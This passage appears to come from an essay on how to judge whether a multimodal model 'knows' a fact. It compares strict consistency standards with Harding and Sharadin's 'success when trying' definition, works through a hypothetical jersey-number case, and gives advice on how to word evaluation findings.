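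On a more demanding view, a model knows a fact only if it uses that fact correctly in all the ordinary ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar test to concepts, entirely in text. Seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When they had to recognize, produce, or edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, failure rates were high across all models and subject areas. A model can therefore be inconsistent without any change of modality.

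This view becomes more demanding as it requires more uses. The same researchers also tested whether models could answer ten further questions about using a concept. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it gets all ten right 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With a 99 percent chance on each question, it gets all ten right 90 percent of the time.

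The choice of standard can change a result more than the choice of model. On GapEval's world knowledge questions, BAGEL was right in both text and pictures 52 percent of the time, and in at least one of them 94 percent. A strict evaluator could say that BAGEL knew about half of the answers, while one who followed Lewis's rule could say that it knew nearly all of them. Some of the difference comes from bad drawings, which count as missing knowledge under the strict standard.

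Taken literally, the demanding view would also imply that there are many ordinary things people don't know. Elga and Rayo mention that cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering slightly left, but most would say the opposite if asked. They can use the information to turn, but not to explain how to ride.

The strict standard is still useful for deciding whether to rely on a model. A teacher who wants both a lesson and a map needs the model to get the names right in each. Lewis's rule is better for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous information, because one way of extracting it may be enough to cause harm.

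### Succeeding when the model tries

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes a definition of capability rather than knowledge. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

An output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation for it. This definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. One way to test whether an output is an attempt is to change the input and see what happens to the answer. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is attempting addition, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that has been told to answer 57 to everything fails the first check, so its correct answer is a coincidence.

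Harding and Sharadin set aside outputs that aren't attempts and look at how often the rest succeed. This would help with some of the results on modality. A model that answers A to every typed question isn't trying to solve the questions, so neither its errors nor its lucky successes are good evidence of whether it could. But if an evaluator has to set aside most of the answers, the few that remain are weak evidence of a reliable ability.

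The definition is generous because it needs only one set of conditions in which the model succeeds. BAGEL's success after reasoning in text would count as evidence that it can draw the invented characters' fruits and flowers, even though it usually failed without reasoning. Harding and Sharadin also recognize narrower abilities that depend on how people will use the model. In a product that doesn't let it reason first, BAGEL would largely lack the ability to draw these fruits and flowers.

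They identify a model by its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt and sampling method as conditions that an evaluator can vary. Having the same network reason therefore changes the conditions, but adding a second model, as when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, changes what the evaluator is testing.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test for trying is hard to apply to very specific abilities, because almost any change to the input changes the task. The test also can't distinguish two processes that always produce the same behaviour; telling them apart would require looking inside the network.

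### One jersey number, four verdicts

Suppose a model learns about an invented player only from pictures of a jersey with the number 10. When asked to draw the jersey, it shows a 10 in 18 of 20 pictures. When asked in text for the number, with no options listed, it answers "69" all 20 times.

The model can write "10" in other contexts, so its wrong text answers aren't a spelling problem. The drawings are good evidence that training linked the player to the number, despite those answers. But the model may have learned only to reproduce two shapes on a shirt. An evaluator could check by asking for a picture of as many footballs as the number on the player's jersey, without stating the number. If the model can draw ten footballs when asked directly, success on this test would show that it had learned a quantity and not just a pattern. Failure would be harder to interpret, because models often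 draw without first working out details like the number.

**Information for a purpose.** An access table would describe the model like this:

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Asked to draw the jersey | The number is 10 |
| Asked in text, with no options | The number is 69 |
| Asked in text, with options | Not tested |
| Allowed to draw before answering in text | Not tested |

This model resembles another of Elga and Rayo's examples more than it resembles Jack, who can't think of a name. In that example, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist sketch a fat man with no beard. Calling the witness confused would be true but incomplete, because it would apply equally to someone who picked beardless men and described a bearded one. Similarly, "the model is inconsistent about the number" would fit a model that drew 69 and wrote 10.

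If knowing something requires using it consistently, the model doesn't know the number, because it can't state it. It would probably also fail if asked in text whether the number was even or whether another player's number was higher. The 18 correct drawings show an ability narrower than knowing the number.

**Success when trying.** The model can clearly draw the player's number. To find out whether it is trying to state the number when asked, an evaluator could reword the question and then ask about other players. If the model answers "69" for everyone, it isn't trying to recall this player's number, and its answers are little evidence of whether it could. If it gives a different number for each player and repeats those numbers when the question is reworded, it is trying and failing.

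SenseNova-U1 also gave 69 when asked in text about Dulmark's jersey. Before this wrong answer, its reasoning, which Li and colleagues print, correctly places the player's name across the shoulders and a large white number below it. This looks like an attempt to describe the jersey, though many jerseys have that layout. If SenseNova-U1 reliably gave the right number after drawing the jersey, Harding and Sharadin's definition would count this as an ability to state the number, since the same network drew and read the picture. If a separate image model had drawn it, the ability would belong to the two models together.

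The four positions share the same account of what the model did but differ on whether the drawings are enough to say that it knows something. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle that.

### How to word the finding

An evaluator can avoid most of this disagreement by reporting the test and not just the verdict. "The model knows the number but can't say it" assumes that the drawings show knowledge, and "the model doesn't know the number" ignores them. A better version would be:

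Given the player's name in text, the model drew the correct number in 18 of 20 attempts when asked for a picture, but gave the correct number in 0 of 20 when asked for a written answer with no options listed.

A precise claim about what a model knows states the form of the question, the form of the answer and whether the model saw any candidate answers. The last detail is easy to leave out, but it can reverse the conclusion. For example, after BAGEL learned to draw new objects, it could often pick an object's name from a list but couldn't supply the name itself. Saying only that BAGEL can or can't name the objects would be misleading.

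If the test is multiple-choice, the report should give the number of options and the score expected from guessing. It should also say whether the model could reason, draw or search before it answered, and whether another model helped.

Saying that a model "knows" something is a prediction about how it will do on other questions, whereas "drew", "wrote" and "picked" only describe what it did. It is safest to keep "knows" for facts that the model gets right when asked in several forms, including at least one that doesn't offer answers to choose from. If a chatbot's design is secret, the evaluator should name the product. "ChatGPT drew Harry Potter with a sword and wrote that he was holding a wand" is true whether the image and the text came from one model or two.
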